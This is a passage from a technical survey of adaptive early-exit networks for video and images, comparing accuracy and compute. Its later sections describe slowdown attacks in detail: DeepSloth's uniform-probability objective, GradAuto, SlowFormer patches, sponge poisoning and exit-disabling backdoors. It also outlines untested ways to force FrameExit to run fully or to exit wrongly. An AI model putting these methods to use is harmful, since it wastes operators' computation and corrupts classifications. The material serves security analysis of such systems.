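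SoF-Net can also end the whole video early. It stops once its top probability exceeds 0.999, subject to a minimum number of frames. On average, 54.3% of frames passed through every layer, 32.3% dropped out partway, and the system never started on the other 13.4%. *Stop or Forward* reports these effects on ActivityNet:

| Version | mAP | GFLOPs per video |
|---|---|---|
| All layers, all 16 frames | 73.7% | 40.3 |
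| With layer skipping | 75.6% | 31.7 |
| With layer skipping and early exit | 75.3% | 27.4 |

Layer skipping improved accuracy because a frame that drops out does not contribute to the final prediction. Many frames dropped out only after the last stage, so removing them saved almost no computation but kept confusing frames out of the average.

AdaFuse works at a finer level, deciding for each channel within a layer whether to compute new features, reuse those from an earlier frame or do neither. In their comparison, Wang and colleagues list it at 73.1% and 61.4 GFLOPs on ActivityNet, well behind FrameExit on both measures. Its results were closer to FrameExit's on the short clips of Mini-Kinetics, at 72.3% and 23.0 GFLOPs.

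### Reusing the previous answer

An object detector for video has to locate the objects in every frame, so it can't stop after a few frames, but it can avoid repeating its work when nothing has changed. In *Temporal Early Exits for Efficient Video Object Detection*, Sabet, Al-Hashimi and colleagues (2021) placed small modules at early layers of the backbone to check whether a frame differs in meaning from the previous ones. If it doesn't, the frame exits there and the detector returns its earlier results. Otherwise, the frame goes through the rest of the network.

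Computation fell by a factor of up to 34 on the CDnet dataset, and mAP fell by 2.2%. Such a large reduction requires very repetitive footage. If the baseline is the same detector running in full on every frame, at most one frame in 34 can have needed the full network, even if the checks took no computation. A fixed camera overlooking a quiet car park might record such footage, but a camera on a moving car would not. Unlike FrameExit's exit, this one depends on whether the scene has changed, so if the detector misses a parked car in one frame, it may repeat the mistake until something moves.

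### Comparison on ActivityNet

Many of these systems have results on ActivityNet with ResNet-50 as the main network. Korbar and colleagues tested SCSampler on other datasets, so its figures here come from later papers.

| System | What it leaves out | mAP | GFLOPs per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCSampler | Low-scoring clips | 72.9% | 42.0 |
| AR-Net | Resolution, some frames | 73.8% | 33.5 |
| AdaFocus, first version | Image regions | 75.0% | 26.6 |
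| SoF-Net | Layers, frames after the exit | 75.3% | 27.4 |
| FrameExit | Frames after the exit | 76.1% | 26.1 |
| OCSampler | Unselected frames | 76.9% | 21.7 |
| Uni-AdaFocus without exits | Image regions, unselected frames | 80.7% | 27.2 |
| Uni-AdaFocus | The same, and frames after the exit | 80.4% | 18.1 |
| Uni-AdaFocus, smaller budget | The same | 78.3% | 9.1 |

FrameExit used a single network and a fixed frame order, and did better than the more elaborate systems before it. On its smaller budget, Uni-AdaFocus later scored 2.2 points more than FrameExit with about a third of the computation. Little of this lead comes from the exits, since Uni-AdaFocus without them scored 4.6 points more than FrameExit with nearly the same computation. Adding the exits cut Uni-AdaFocus's computation by a third and lowered its score by 0.3 points.

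The systems use the same main network but differ in other ways. SoF-Net works on frames of 168 by 168 pixels, and most of the others add a MobileNetV2 for the preview. Training methods also differ, and they improved over the years. The second version of AdaFocus kept the same basic design and gained nine points from better training alone.

AdaFrame (71.5% at 79.0 GFLOPs) and LiteEval (72.7% at 95.1 GFLOPs) don't belong in the table because their main network was ResNet-101, which needs 1.9 times as much computation per frame as ResNet-50. Switching to ResNet-50 would bring them to roughly 42 and 50 GFLOPs, still well above FrameExit, and would probably lower their accuracy. Ada3D uses 42.2 GFLOPs per clip, and its tests used ten clips per video, which takes about 422 GFLOPs. FrameExit with the efficient X3D-S backbone scored 86.0% at 9.8 GFLOPs, compared with 82.6% for Ada3D.

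The ranking changes for live video, where frames arrive in playing order. *Stop or Forward* tested a version of FrameExit that took frames in that order. This version scored 73.7% at 27.6 GFLOPs, 1.6 points below SoF-Net at almost the same computation.

### How the savings combine

Wang and colleagues measured the three kinds of saving in Uni-AdaFocus separately by replacing each adaptive choice with a simple alternative: whole frames instead of patches, evenly spaced frames instead of selected ones, and random exits instead of exits based on entropy. These are ActivityNet scores at two average budgets:

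| What adapts to the video | 11.0 GFLOPs | 24.4 GFLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.8% | 65.8% |
| Exits only | 46.4% | 70.7% |
| Frames only | 55.6% | 72.3% |
| Regions only | 54.2% | 76.9% |
| Frames and regions | 62.6% | 78.5% |
| Frames, regions and exits | 69.6% | 79.5% |

At the smaller budget, exits, frame selection and cropping gain 4.6, 13.8 and 12.4 points separately. Together they gain 27.8 points, close to the sum of 30.8. At the larger budget, the separate gains sum to 22.5 points, but the combined gain is only 13.7. With more computation available, any one method already provides much of the gain the others would have added.

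Early exits also help most when computation is scarce. Adding them to the other two methods gains 7.0 points at 11.0 GFLOPs but only 1.0 point at 24.4 GFLOPs. FrameExit is a very different recogniser, but its advantage over using a fixed number of frames also shrank as the budget grew.

The first row of the table is a weak baseline, however. Three whole frames for every video, in FrameExit's order, scored 60.8% at 12.4 GFLOPs, far above the 41.8% here. One probable reason is the order of the frames. In a related test, Wang and colleagues compared ways of choosing frames after 1, 4 and 16 of them:

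| Frame choice | 1 frame | 4 frames | 16 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 33.5% | 59.6% | 78.3% |
| From the middle of the video | 46.6% | 61.9% | 75.0% |
| Learned selection | 45.7% | 67.4% | 79.6% |

Learned selection of the first frame did no better than taking the middle of the video, which is where FrameExit starts. If the evenly spaced frames ran in playing order, the first came from the opening of the video, and part of the gain from selecting frames comes from not starting there. Selection helped most at around four frames, and by 16 frames it was only 1.3 points ahead of even spacing.

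The reduced computation also shortened running time, at least in large batches. Wang and colleagues built one version of Uni-AdaFocus on TSM, a method that lets an image network exchange features between neighbouring frames. On Something-Something V2, it needed a quarter of the computation of a comparable TSM network and processed 569 videos a second instead of 218. The test ran on an Nvidia 3090 with batches of 128 videos, and finished videos left the batch at each exit. The exits alone reduced computation from 11.8 to 8.8 GFLOPs and raised the speed from 475 to 569 videos a second, with almost the same accuracy.

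On single videos, however, the first version of AdaFocus was slower than a plain recogniser. In *Stop or Forward*'s timings on a Titan Xp, AdaFocus took 165 milliseconds per video, compared with 111 for the plain recogniser, which processed all 16 frames, 121 for AR-Net and 75 for SoF-Net. It used the fewest operations of the adaptive systems tested but took the longest, probably because it runs a small network, a policy network and a large network in turn, which adds overhead that a batch would spread over many videos.

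### What a preview costs

Selecting frames helps a recogniser find brief events, but how brief an event it can find depends on how much of the video it previews. SCSampler scores every clip, so it can in principle find a two-second goal in a one-hour recording. AdaFrame and Uni-AdaFocus preview 16 frames, which are about seven seconds apart in an ActivityNet video of average length (117 seconds), so a two-second event can easily fall between them. Uni-AdaFocus can choose among 48 frames, about 2.4 seconds apart, but it has to estimate the value of most of them from their neighbours.

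The preview also sets a minimum amount of computation for every video. A patch of 128 by 128 pixels has about a third of the pixels of a full frame, so ResNet-50 should need about 1.3 GFLOPs per patch and 21.5 for all 16. Without exits, Uni-AdaFocus uses 27.2 GFLOPs, which leaves nearly 6 for the preview and the policy network. At the 9.1 GFLOPs setting, the preview would account for more than half of the average computation, and the large network would process two or three patches per video. FrameExit can use less computation on the easiest videos because it can answer after a single frame, which takes 4.1 GFLOPs.

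A system with a preview must also store and maintain a second network, and if the preview covers the whole video, recognition can't begin until the recording is complete. FrameExit also has to wait for the complete recording. Decoding the preview can add more computation. SCSampler's visual scorer reads the compressed data directly, but AdaFrame and Uni-AdaFocus have to decode their preview frames even when the recogniser then stops almost immediately.

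Early exit is still used alongside these methods. *MistExit* used it for live video in 2026. The image recogniser that Li, Wang and Wang described the same year combines it with a preview and selected close-ups, much as Uni-AdaFocus does for video. In such designs, the exit no longer provides most of the saving, but it is still the reason computation varies between inputs. In Uni-AdaFocus, the full-to-average ratio is 1.5 at the 18.1 GFLOPs setting and 3.0 at the 9.1 GFLOPs setting, compared with 1.6 for FrameExit.

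## How can an attacker force the full computation?

To make a conditional network do more work, an attacker has to change the decisions that let it skip computation. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on image networks. In *ILFO*, Haque, Chauhan and colleagues (2020) present what they believe was the first such attack, which targets layer-skipping networks. A network's final output doesn't show how much energy it will use on an image, so ILFO uses the intermediate outputs as a proxy for energy use and adjusts the pixels accordingly. With very small changes to the images, it restored up to 100% of the computation that skipping had saved.

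On average, ILFO restored less. *GradAuto* (Pan, Zheng and colleagues) reports averages of 84% on CIFAR-10 and 81% on ImageNet for SkipNet, a ResNet that skips blocks of layers. For a version of SkipNet that skips more, ILFO restored only 47%.

These percentages don't show how much extra work the victim does, because that also depends on how much the network was saving. If it saves a share s of the full computation and the attack undoes a share r of that saving, the average computation grows by a factor of

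1 + r × s / (1 − s)

The ordinary SkipNet saved only about 15% of the computation, so undoing the whole saving adds about 18%. For a network that saves 75%, undoing it all quadruples the computation. When r is 1, the computation is multiplied by the ratio of full to average computation.

### DeepSloth and the efficacy score

DeepSloth is the main attack on networks with early exits. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) presented it in *A Panda?* at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2021. The team included the three researchers who wrote *Shallow-Deep Networks*. They attacked that method's versions of VGG-16, MobileNet and ResNet-56, with 14, 14 and 27 exits, and an MSDNet with six, using test images from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

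The attacker can alter images before they reach the network, for example by compromising the camera. Each colour value may change by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, so that people don't notice. In the main experiments the attack is white-box, meaning the attacker knows the network's weights and training data. The attacker aims to stop images from exiting early, whatever the network's final answer is.

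Hong and colleagues define a score called efficacy to compare networks with different numbers of exits. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of test images that have exited against the fraction of the full computation used. Efficacy is close to 1 if nearly all images exit very early and 0 if none exits before the end.

In the earlier example with exits after 2, 5 and 10 units, no inputs have left before 20% of the full computation, 60% have left between 20% and 50%, and 85% have left between 50% and 100%. The area is 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.605. The average cost in that example was 3.95 units out of 10, and 1 − 0.395 is also 0.605. Drawn in steps like this, the curve always gives

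efficacy = 1 − average cost / full cost

Hong and colleagues join the points with sloping lines instead, which raises the score slightly. The difference is small for a network with many exits, so their scores still give the approximate share of computation used. VGG-16's efficacy of 0.77 on CIFAR-10 means that it used about a quarter of its full computation on average.

### Why ordinary adversarial examples leave early

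An attacker could first try existing adversarial examples, since an image that causes a wrong answer might also keep the network from exiting early. Hong and colleagues tested several attacks designed to cause wrong answers, most of them forms of projected gradient descent (PGD), which raises the loss in small steps.

These attacks often made the networks faster. A version of PGD that targets all the exits cut VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89% to 10% but raised its efficacy from 0.77 to 0.85. For ResNet-56, accuracy fell from 87% to 1% and efficacy rose from 0.52 to 0.82, so its average computation dropped from about half of the full amount to less than a fifth.

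These attacks fail to force the full computation because they produce confident errors. They usually raise the loss by moving probability from the correct class to a wrong one. An exit that gives "truck" a probability of 0.95 for a picture of a bird is wrong, but it still passes a threshold of 0.8, so the network stops. Standard PGD, which targets only the final output, also changes the features in the early layers too little to disturb the early exits, and VGG-16's efficacy stayed about the same, at 0.79.

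Early-exit models for text can behave differently. Gu and colleagues cite a study of BERT with early exits in which ordinary misclassification attacks also slowed the model. The study attributes the slowdowns to the model's confidence rising and falling from one layer to the next.

### Making every exit undecided

DeepSloth keeps the procedure of PGD but changes its goal. For every exit except the last, it pushes the output towards equal probabilities for all classes. If v is the change to the image x, F_i is the output of exit i, and u is the list of equal probabilities (1/C for each of C classes), the attacker looks for a small v that minimises

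ℓ(F₁(x + v), u) + ℓ(F₂(x + v), u) + … + ℓ(F_(K−1)(x + v), u)

Here ℓ is again cross-entropy, but measured against equal probabilities instead of the correct label. With three classes, it is the average of −ln p over the three probabilities. The confident output (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) gives 2.03, the undecided output (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) gives 1.12, and three equal probabilities give the minimum of 1.10. Lowering the sum therefore makes every early exit less confident.

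Equal probabilities have the lowest possible top probability and the highest possible entropy, so an output close to them fails both confidence and entropy tests. The attacker doesn't need to know the thresholds. Nearly equal probabilities should also fail a test based on the margin between the two highest scores. They might pass the patience rule, though, because one class still has the highest probability and successive exits might happen to agree on it. Hong and colleagues tested only confidence and entropy rules.

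DeepSloth also changes a network's features differently from PGD. In an early block of VGG-16, it disturbed them slightly more than the PGD attacks did, which helps explain how it gets past the first exits. In the middle blocks, DeepSloth kept the features closer to those of the original images, while PGD had already moved them far away, towards a confident wrong answer.

### Results with full knowledge of the network

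DeepSloth removed 90% to 100% of the networks' efficacy when it used a separate perturbation for each image. The table gives efficacy, with accuracy in brackets. The two right-hand columns show weaker versions of the attack, which reuse one perturbation for all images or for all images of one class.

| Network and dataset | No attack | One per image | One for all images | One per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
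| MSDNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.89 (85%) | 0.06 (17%) | 0.85 (65%) | 0.82 (32%) |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.77 (88%) | 0.01 (13%) | 0.62 (65%) | 0.47 (35%) |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.83 (87%) | 0.01 (12%) | 0.73 (61%) | 0.60 (30%) |
| MSDNet, Tiny ImageNet | 0.64 (55%) | 0.06 (7%) | 0.58 (46%) | 0.41 (21%) |
| VGG-16, Tiny ImageNet | 0.39 (57%) | 0.00 (2%) | 0.31 (47%) | 0.20 (28%) |
| MobileNet, Tiny ImageNet | 0.42 (57%) | 0.02 (6%) | 0.33 (47%) | 0.21 (27%) |

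Losing all efficacy increases computation more for some networks than for others. On CIFAR-10, the attack raised VGG-16 from about a quarter of its full computation to nearly all of it, about a fourfold increase. On Tiny ImageNet, VGG-16 was already using about 60%, so its computation rose only about 1.6 times. ResNet-56 had an efficacy of just 0.25 on Tiny ImageNet, so reducing this to zero raised average computation by only about a third.

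The standard attack also ruins accuracy, which might alert the victim. An attacker can avoid this by setting the target probability of the correct class slightly above the others, so that the network still ranks that class first but isn't confident enough to stop early. On CIFAR-10, this version left VGG-16 with 81% accuracy and an efficacy of 0.02, while a version that favoured a wrong class gave 4% accuracy and an efficacy of 0.01. In cloud services, the person who uses the answers may not be the one who pays for the computation, so an attacker who wants to harm only the company paying for it can leave the answers mostly intact.

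The result also depends on how the experiment limits changes to the image. When Hong and colleagues limited the combined size of all the changes instead of the largest single change, the attack was weaker but still serious. VGG-16's efficacy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.12 under one limit of this kind and 0.22 under another.

### Reusing one perturbation

Making a separate perturbation for each image takes several forward and backward passes through the network, which is more arithmetic than the victim does to classify the image. An attacker who only wants to waste computation would therefore use more of it than the victim loses. A universal perturbation, one fixed change that works on many images, avoids this problem. Hong and colleagues computed theirs from 200 to 250 training images, which took about two seconds for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. An attacker could then add it to any number of images with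 almost no further computation.

The saving makes the attack weaker. The paper's introduction says these perturbations reduce efficacy by 5% to 45%. Its detailed results give 3% to 21% for a single perturbation used on every input and 8% to 50% for one made for a particular class. Random noise of the same strength reduced efficacy by about 3% at most, so the perturbations do more than add noise.

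For a network that normally stops early, computation increases by more than these percentages. When VGG-16's efficacy on CIFAR-10 falls from 0.77 to 0.62, a drop of about 20%, its average computation rises from roughly 23% to 38% of the full amount, which is about 1.6 times as much. With one perturbation per class, its computation more than doubles.

MSDNet resisted universal perturbations better than the converted networks. Looser exit thresholds also helped. When Hong and colleagues loosened VGG-16's thresholds, allowing earlier exits with a greater loss of accuracy, its efficacy on CIFAR-10 was 0.89 without an attack and 0.86 with the universal perturbation. However, its accuracy on ordinary images was 79%, compared with 88% at the stricter setting, and a perturbation made for each image still cut efficacy to 0.04.

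### Attacking an unknown network

In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the victim's weights. One approach is to train a substitute network, compute perturbations for it and hope that they also work on the victim. Hong and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, mostly against VGG-16, whose efficacy was 0.77 before the attack:

- With an MSDNet as the substitute, efficacy fell to 0.63. In the opposite direction, perturbations made for VGG-16 barely affected MSDNet, which went from 0.89 to 0.87.
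- With another VGG-16 trained on part of the victim's data, efficacy fell to 0.66 when the attacker had 10% of the data, 0.50 with 25% and 0.45 with half.
- With a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, a different collection with different classes, efficacy fell to 0.63.

The attacker therefore gains most from knowing the victim's architecture and a good part of its training data. Even so, a fall from 0.77 to 0.63 means about 1.6 times as much computation. The CIFAR-100 result is more worrying in practice, because anyone can collect roughly similar images. But CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both contain small photographs of everyday objects, so the test shows less about victims that process other kinds of images, such as medical scans.

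Perturbations made for MSDNet also affected SkipNet, which has no early exits. They reduced SkipNet's computational savings from about 50% to about 32%, so the network did over a third more work, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 37%. Hong and colleagues take this to suggest that the two networks' mechanisms for saving computation share a weakness. A plausible explanation is that both respond to how difficult an image looks.

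Another black-box method uses measurements of energy use. *EREBA* (Haque, Yadlapalli and colleagues, 2022) generated test inputs that increased the energy consumption of adaptive networks by 2,000%, to about 21 times the original amount. According to Gu and colleagues, the method learns to estimate a network's energy use and then searches for inputs with high estimates. They give 2,000% as the maximum increase. If restoring skipped computation accounted for the whole increase, the original input must have used less than 5% of the full network. Few networks save that much on an average input.

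### Splitting the network between a device and the cloud

A missed exit can add more delay when the rest of the network runs on another machine. A small device may run the layers up to the first exit and send an image to a cloud server only if the confidence at that exit is too low. Hong and colleagues split MSDNet this way and estimated that each round trip to a nearby server added about 11 milliseconds.

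Without an attack, the device sent 5% of CIFAR-10 images and 67% of Tiny ImageNet images to the cloud, so the average delay per image was about 0.5 milliseconds on CIFAR-10 and 7.4 on Tiny ImageNet. DeepSloth only had to defeat the first exit to cause the transfers that the split was meant to avoid. It raised the shares sent to the cloud to 96% and 99.97%, and both average delays to about 11 milliseconds.

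The abstract of *A Panda?* says that the attack "amplifies the latency by 1.5-5×" in this setting, and an appendix describes the same range as an increase in the device's response time. The experiment, however, compares the victim's added delay with the attacker's computing time. Computing each perturbation took about 2 milliseconds, and the victim's average delay grew by about 10 milliseconds on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on Tiny ImageNet. These increases are 5 and 1.8 times the attacker's time, close to the published range. Gu and colleagues also read the figure as relative to the attacker's effort, and the paper's description of the experiment supports them.

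Compared with the normal delay, the increase was about 1.5 times on Tiny ImageNet and about 20 times on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is so large partly because these averages count only the trips to the server. If the device also spent 5 milliseconds running its own layers on each image, the average would rise from about 5.5 to 16 milliseconds, or roughly three times. The attacker's time of 2 milliseconds is also optimistic, because it was measured on a Tesla V100, a data-centre graphics card far more powerful than the small devices in this scenario.

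Gu and colleagues note that most papers on attacks that force the full computation report only the victim's losses, and they cite DeepSloth as a rare exception that also reports the attacker's effort. They find the same weakness in newer systems that pass uncertain inputs from a device to a larger cloud model, such as the one GateDrain attacks.

### Gates, channels and tokens

The same principle applies to networks that skip other things, although the attacker needs a different target for each mechanism. GradAuto attacks networks in which gates switch layers or channels on. Each gate computes a value G from the features, and the layer or channel runs if G reaches a threshold τ. The attacker lowers the sum of

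λ × max(τ − G, 0)

over all gates, where λ is the share of the network's computation that the gate controls. An open gate adds nothing to the sum, while a closed gate adds more the further it is below the threshold and the more computation it controls. If τ is 0.5, a closed gate at 0.2 that controls 10% of the computation adds 0.03.

Pan and colleagues found that simply following the gradient of this sum works poorly. The gradient jumps whenever a gate opens, and a change to the input that opens one gate may close another. GradAuto limits the jumps and removes the part of each change that would close gates already open. In seven tests on SkipNet, SACT (which also varies its depth) and ManiDP (which skips channels), GradAuto restored all the saved computation in every test but one. In that test, on the version of SkipNet that skips more, it restored 88.9%, compared with 46.9% for ILFO.

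Some image transformers save computation by dropping tokens, or image patches, that seem unimportant. *SlowFormer*, by Navaneet, Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues, attacked three of these networks, A-ViT, ATS and AdaViT, with a small square that covers 8% of the image. The attacker optimises the square once for each network and pastes the same one on every image. This seems more feasible outside a laboratory than changing every pixel, which requires access to the link between the camera and the processor. However, the experiments added the square digitally and measured the number of operations instead of power use.

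Ordinary adversarial squares, designed to cause wrong answers, again tended to reduce computation. On the smallest ATS network, one lowered it from 0.84 to 0.61 GFLOPs. ATS keeps tokens according to how much attention they receive, and it keeps fewer when attention is concentrated on a few. A square that dominates the network's answer probably draws attention away from the other tokens. Against ATS, SlowFormer aims for equal attention across all tokens, much as DeepSloth aims for equal probabilities, and it raised computation to 1.0 GFLOPs.

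The table shows what share of the computational saving each attack undid and how much computation increased as a result. The value for VGG-16 is estimated from its efficacy. All tests used ImageNet except where the table lists CIFAR-10.

| Network | What it skips | Normal share of full computation | Saving undone | Increase in computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 with exits, CIFAR-10 | Layers after the exit | About 25% | 99% | About 4 times |
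| SkipNet | Layers | 85% | 100% | 1.2 times |
| SkipNet, version that skips more | Layers | 70% | 89% | 1.4 times |
| ManiDP | Channels | 51% | 100% | 2.0 times |
| A-ViT, Tiny | Tokens | 69% | 100% | 1.4 times |
| A-ViT, Tiny, CIFAR-10 | Tokens | 9% | 41% | 5.3 times |
| ATS, Small | Tokens | 67% | 60% | 1.3 times |
| AdaViT, Small | Tokens, attention heads and blocks | 49% | 40% | 1.4 times |

The share of the saving that an attack undoes can mislead, as the two A-ViT rows show. On ImageNet, SlowFormer undid all of A-ViT's saving, but computation rose by less than half. On CIFAR-10, it undid only 41% of the saving but multiplied computation by more than five, because A-ViT had been dropping most tokens by the second layer. The attack on AdaViT was also stronger than its share suggests, since even an attacker who could replace the entire image raised computation to only 4.18 of the possible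 4.6 GFLOPs.

Smaller squares still worked on A-ViT. A square covering 2% of the image undid 90% of the computation saved by the Tiny network, and one covering 0.5% undid 27%. The square worked anywhere in the image, but a square made for one network did not work on another. As with DeepSloth, the attacker could choose whether to reduce accuracy. A square designed to preserve it undid 92% of the saving and left accuracy at 68.5%, compared with 71.4% without an attack.

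DeSparsify attacks the same three transformers with faint changes to the image. According to Gu and colleagues, the attack forces the transformers to keep all their tokens, which raises their computation by 44% to 100% without changing their predictions. Gu and colleagues also describe SAME, an attack that made early-exit versions of BERT and related language models up to five times slower.

### Disabling exits during training

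An attacker who can influence training can slow the network without computing a perturbation for each image. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, describes a backdoor for networks with early exits. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a small patch or simulated rain, and adds a term to the training objective that raises the entropy of every exit when the trigger is present. The trained network still lets ordinary images exit early but keeps running on images with the trigger. DeepSloth creates the same uncertainty at the exits by changing pixels, while this attack builds it into the weights. A trigger such as rain could also appear without anyone tampering with the camera.

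Poisoned training can also make the layers themselves use more energy. Some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (*Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, 2022) trained networks to lose most of this saving on every input, including networks without exits. The attacker needs to control only a few of the updates to the model, which is possible if the owner pays an outside company to train it or trains it jointly with many other parties. Gu and colleagues report that controlling 5% to 15% of the updates raised energy use by up to 1.57 times on a simulated chip and changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points. Ordinary graphics cards generally don't skip individual zeros, so the attack would have little effect on them.

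Gu and colleagues also describe a version for networks with several exits that makes inputs pass through more layers and makes each layer use more energy. The full-to-average ratio limits only the first effect. If a network's ratio is 4 and poisoning makes each layer use 1.5 times as much energy, the total could rise to six times the normal average.

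## Can a video recogniser such as FrameExit be attacked through its exits?

FrameExit can probably be attacked through its exits, but as of late 2026 nobody appears to have published a slowdown attack on it or on any similar action recogniser. Published attacks target image networks with exits, video recognisers without exits, and video-language models, which write answers to questions about a video. The weaknesses described here are therefore inferred from FrameExit's design and from those attacks, not from experiments on FrameExit.

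### The most an attacker could gain

FrameExit never runs more than ten steps, so an attack on its exits can't raise the computation for a video above the cost of all ten. For the average, the limit is the full-to-average ratio, which equals 1/(1 − s) if the exits normally save a share s of the computation. The figures that Ghodrati and colleagues published give these limits:

| FrameExit version | Average GFLOPs | GFLOPs for ten steps | Share saved | Largest increase |
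|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ActivityNet | 26.1 | 41.2 | 37% | 1.6 times |
| ResNet-50, Mini-Kinetics | 19.7 | 41.2 | 52% | 2.1 times |
| ResNet-50, HVU, β = 0.00001 | 18.7 | 41.2 | 55% | 2.2 times |
| EfficientNet-b3, HVU, β = 0.01 | 5.7 | 18.0 | 68% | 3.2 times |
| ResNet-50, HVU, β = 0.001 | 8.6 | 41.2 | 79% | 4.8 times |

An attacker can increase computation by a larger factor when the exits normally save more. On HVU, raising β from 0.00001 to 0.001 cuts average computation by more than half, but raises the largest possible increase from 2.2 to 4.8 times. The largest possible increase in running time is about 1.45 times on ActivityNet with the graphics card that Ghodrati and colleagues used.

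An attack can increase the computation for a single video by more than these averages. A video that normally exits after the first frame would take ten times as much computation if an attack made it run to the end, while one that already runs to the end would take no more. The average rises less if the attacker controls only some of the videos. If an attack made a typical tenth of the videos in the last row of the table run to the end, the average would rise from 8.6 to 11.9 GFLOPs, a factor of 1.4.

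Other video systems could lose larger savings. The object detector by Sabet and colleagues, which reuses its previous results when a scene hasn't changed, cut computation by a factor of up to 34 on mostly static footage. A flickering light that made every frame look new might undo most of that saving without any adversarial perturbation.

### Keeping the gates shut

FrameExit's gates are small differentiable networks, so an attacker who has the weights can follow their gradients. The attacker would run all ten steps whatever the gates output, as the training procedure does, and adjust the pixels to lower

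−ln(1 − g₁) − ln(1 − g₂) − … − ln(1 − g₉)

where g_t is the output of gate t. This is FrameExit's own gate loss, up to a constant factor, with every pseudo-label set to "continue". It leaves out the tenth gate, which has no practical effect.

An attack must keep all nine gates closed to make FrameExit process all ten frames, but a partly successful attack still makes it process most of them. If each gate had a 5% chance of opening despite the attack, independently of the others, 63% of videos would use all ten frames and the average would be 8.0 frames.

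The DeepSloth attack on image networks makes every classifier's prediction uncertain. That may not be enough against FrameExit, because its gates use features rather than class probabilities. A gate could still open when its classifier gave two classes similar probabilities. DeepSloth would suit Uni-AdaFocus better, since its exits depend directly on the entropy of the prediction.

The fixed order of frames helps the attacker, because anyone who knows the length of a video can work out which ten frames could reach the backbone. Altering only those ten would be enough, and at 25 frames a second each would be on screen for 40 milliseconds. With a recogniser that selects frames by content, the attacker would also have to predict or control the selection. If the service trims the video, however, the positions shift. Cutting two seconds from the end moves the middle frame by one second, or 25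 frames, so the altered frame would probably go unused. Someone tampering with a live camera may not know where a clip will start or end.

If disagreement between successive summaries can prevent a wrong exit, an attacker might also create disagreement to prevent a correct one. Under max pooling, the attacker would make each frame raise features that earlier frames had left low. A summary of 4,096 features would provide about 400 for each of the ten frames. This wouldn't help at the first gate, which has no earlier summary to compare.

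As with DeepSloth, computing a separate perturbation for every video would take far more computation than the attack adds for the victim. A backward pass needs roughly twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, so adjusting all ten frames once takes about 120 GFLOPs with ResNet-50, and an attack usually needs many adjustments. The attack adds at most 37 GFLOPs to the victim's computation on any one video. A universal perturbation would avoid this problem because the attacker could reuse it across videos, but nobody has tested whether one exists for FrameExit's gates.

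An attacker might know the backbone but not the gates. Haque and Yang (2023), in *Dynamic Neural Network is All You Need*, tested a similar situation on image networks. They computed ordinary adversarial examples on networks without exits, then ran them on the versions with exits. On CIFAR-10, 25% to 37% of the images altered with a simple one-step attack exited MobileNet and VGG-16 more than one exit later than they had before being altered. Haque and Yang considered the extra computation minor. The same delay would matter more in FrameExit, where each further exit requires another full pass through the backbone.

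Someone who uploads their own videos may not need to alter any pixels, because some videos never satisfy a gate and the uploader can send those. Rearranging frames might also work. FrameExit processes the ninth of ten evenly spaced frames last, so an uploader could move the clearest frame there and put the least informative ones in the middle and at both ends. With an image backbone, pooling ignores frame order, so the tenth classifier would give the same answer, but FrameExit would probably process more frames before exiting.

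### Stopping too soon

An attacker can also try to make FrameExit classify the video before it processes the frames that matter. If the first gate opens on the middle frame, the backbone never processes the rest of the video. This lowers the computation to 4.1 GFLOPs, so monitoring for unusually high computation would not detect the attack.

Forcing an early exit looks easier than forcing a slowdown, because the attacker has to open one gate instead of keeping nine shut. The first summary contains the features of a single frame, so the first classifier and gate act as an image classifier with an exit, and methods for attacking image networks apply almost directly. Training with a small β makes the first gate open rarely on ordinary videos, but it doesn't guarantee that the gate will be as strict on a new input.

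Here too, an uploader might not need a perturbation. Placing a clear still of someone playing the piano at the midpoint of a fight video could be enough for FrameExit to label the whole video as piano playing. If the first gate did not trigger an exit, the uploader could also put the same still at the beginning and end. The first three summaries would then be identical, so the second and third gates would detect no disagreement between them.

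Haque and Yang designed an attack on image networks that changes the answer at every early exit without changing the final one. An audit that disabled the exits could miss a similar attack on FrameExit, because the ten-frame answer would be correct while the system in use gave a wrong one. Their attack targets the answers at the exits, but a wrong answer there does harm only if the network stops at that exit. *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026) covers image networks that an attacker has tampered with to make certain inputs stop at a designated exit.

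In FrameExit's exit matrix, accuracy fell considerably when videos exited early but hardly changed when they exited late. An attack that forces early exits would therefore probably produce wrong answers, while one that delays exits might only increase computation and be harder to notice. But Ghodrati and colleagues used unaltered videos and read off the answers at other exits, so the matrix doesn't show that an attacker can change the gates' decisions, or how much the necessary pixel changes would themselves damage the answers.

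### Evidence from other action recognisers

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Just One Moment*, showed that altering a single frame can change a recogniser's answer. They attacked I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN on 4,000 Kinetics videos, using the models' weights to alter one frame in each 32-frame clip. When each colour value could change by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, the attack changed the answer for 60% to 83% of videos. With a limit of 8, it changed the answer for 91% to 99%. Fifteen volunteers compared altered videos with the originals and reported differences less often than they did for pairs of identical videos.

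These results make a one-frame attack on FrameExit plausible, but the three models are static and the attack only changed their answers. Hwang and colleagues also chose the most vulnerable frame position for each model. In SlowFast, the weak positions were the eight frames that both of its parallel networks process. In I3D, the weak positions came from layers that skip positions in time and rely much more on some frames than on others. FrameExit's image backbone has no such layers, and its middle frame is important because FrameExit processes it first.

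They also tested an attack for live video, where the attacker doesn't know when a clip begins. Repeating a universal perturbation on four frames out of every 32 changed the answer for more than 70% of clips. The same pattern would work less well against FrameExit, because its ten frames are far apart. Each of them, including the middle frame, would have only a one in eight chance of being altered, though at least one of the ten would be altered in about 74% of videos.

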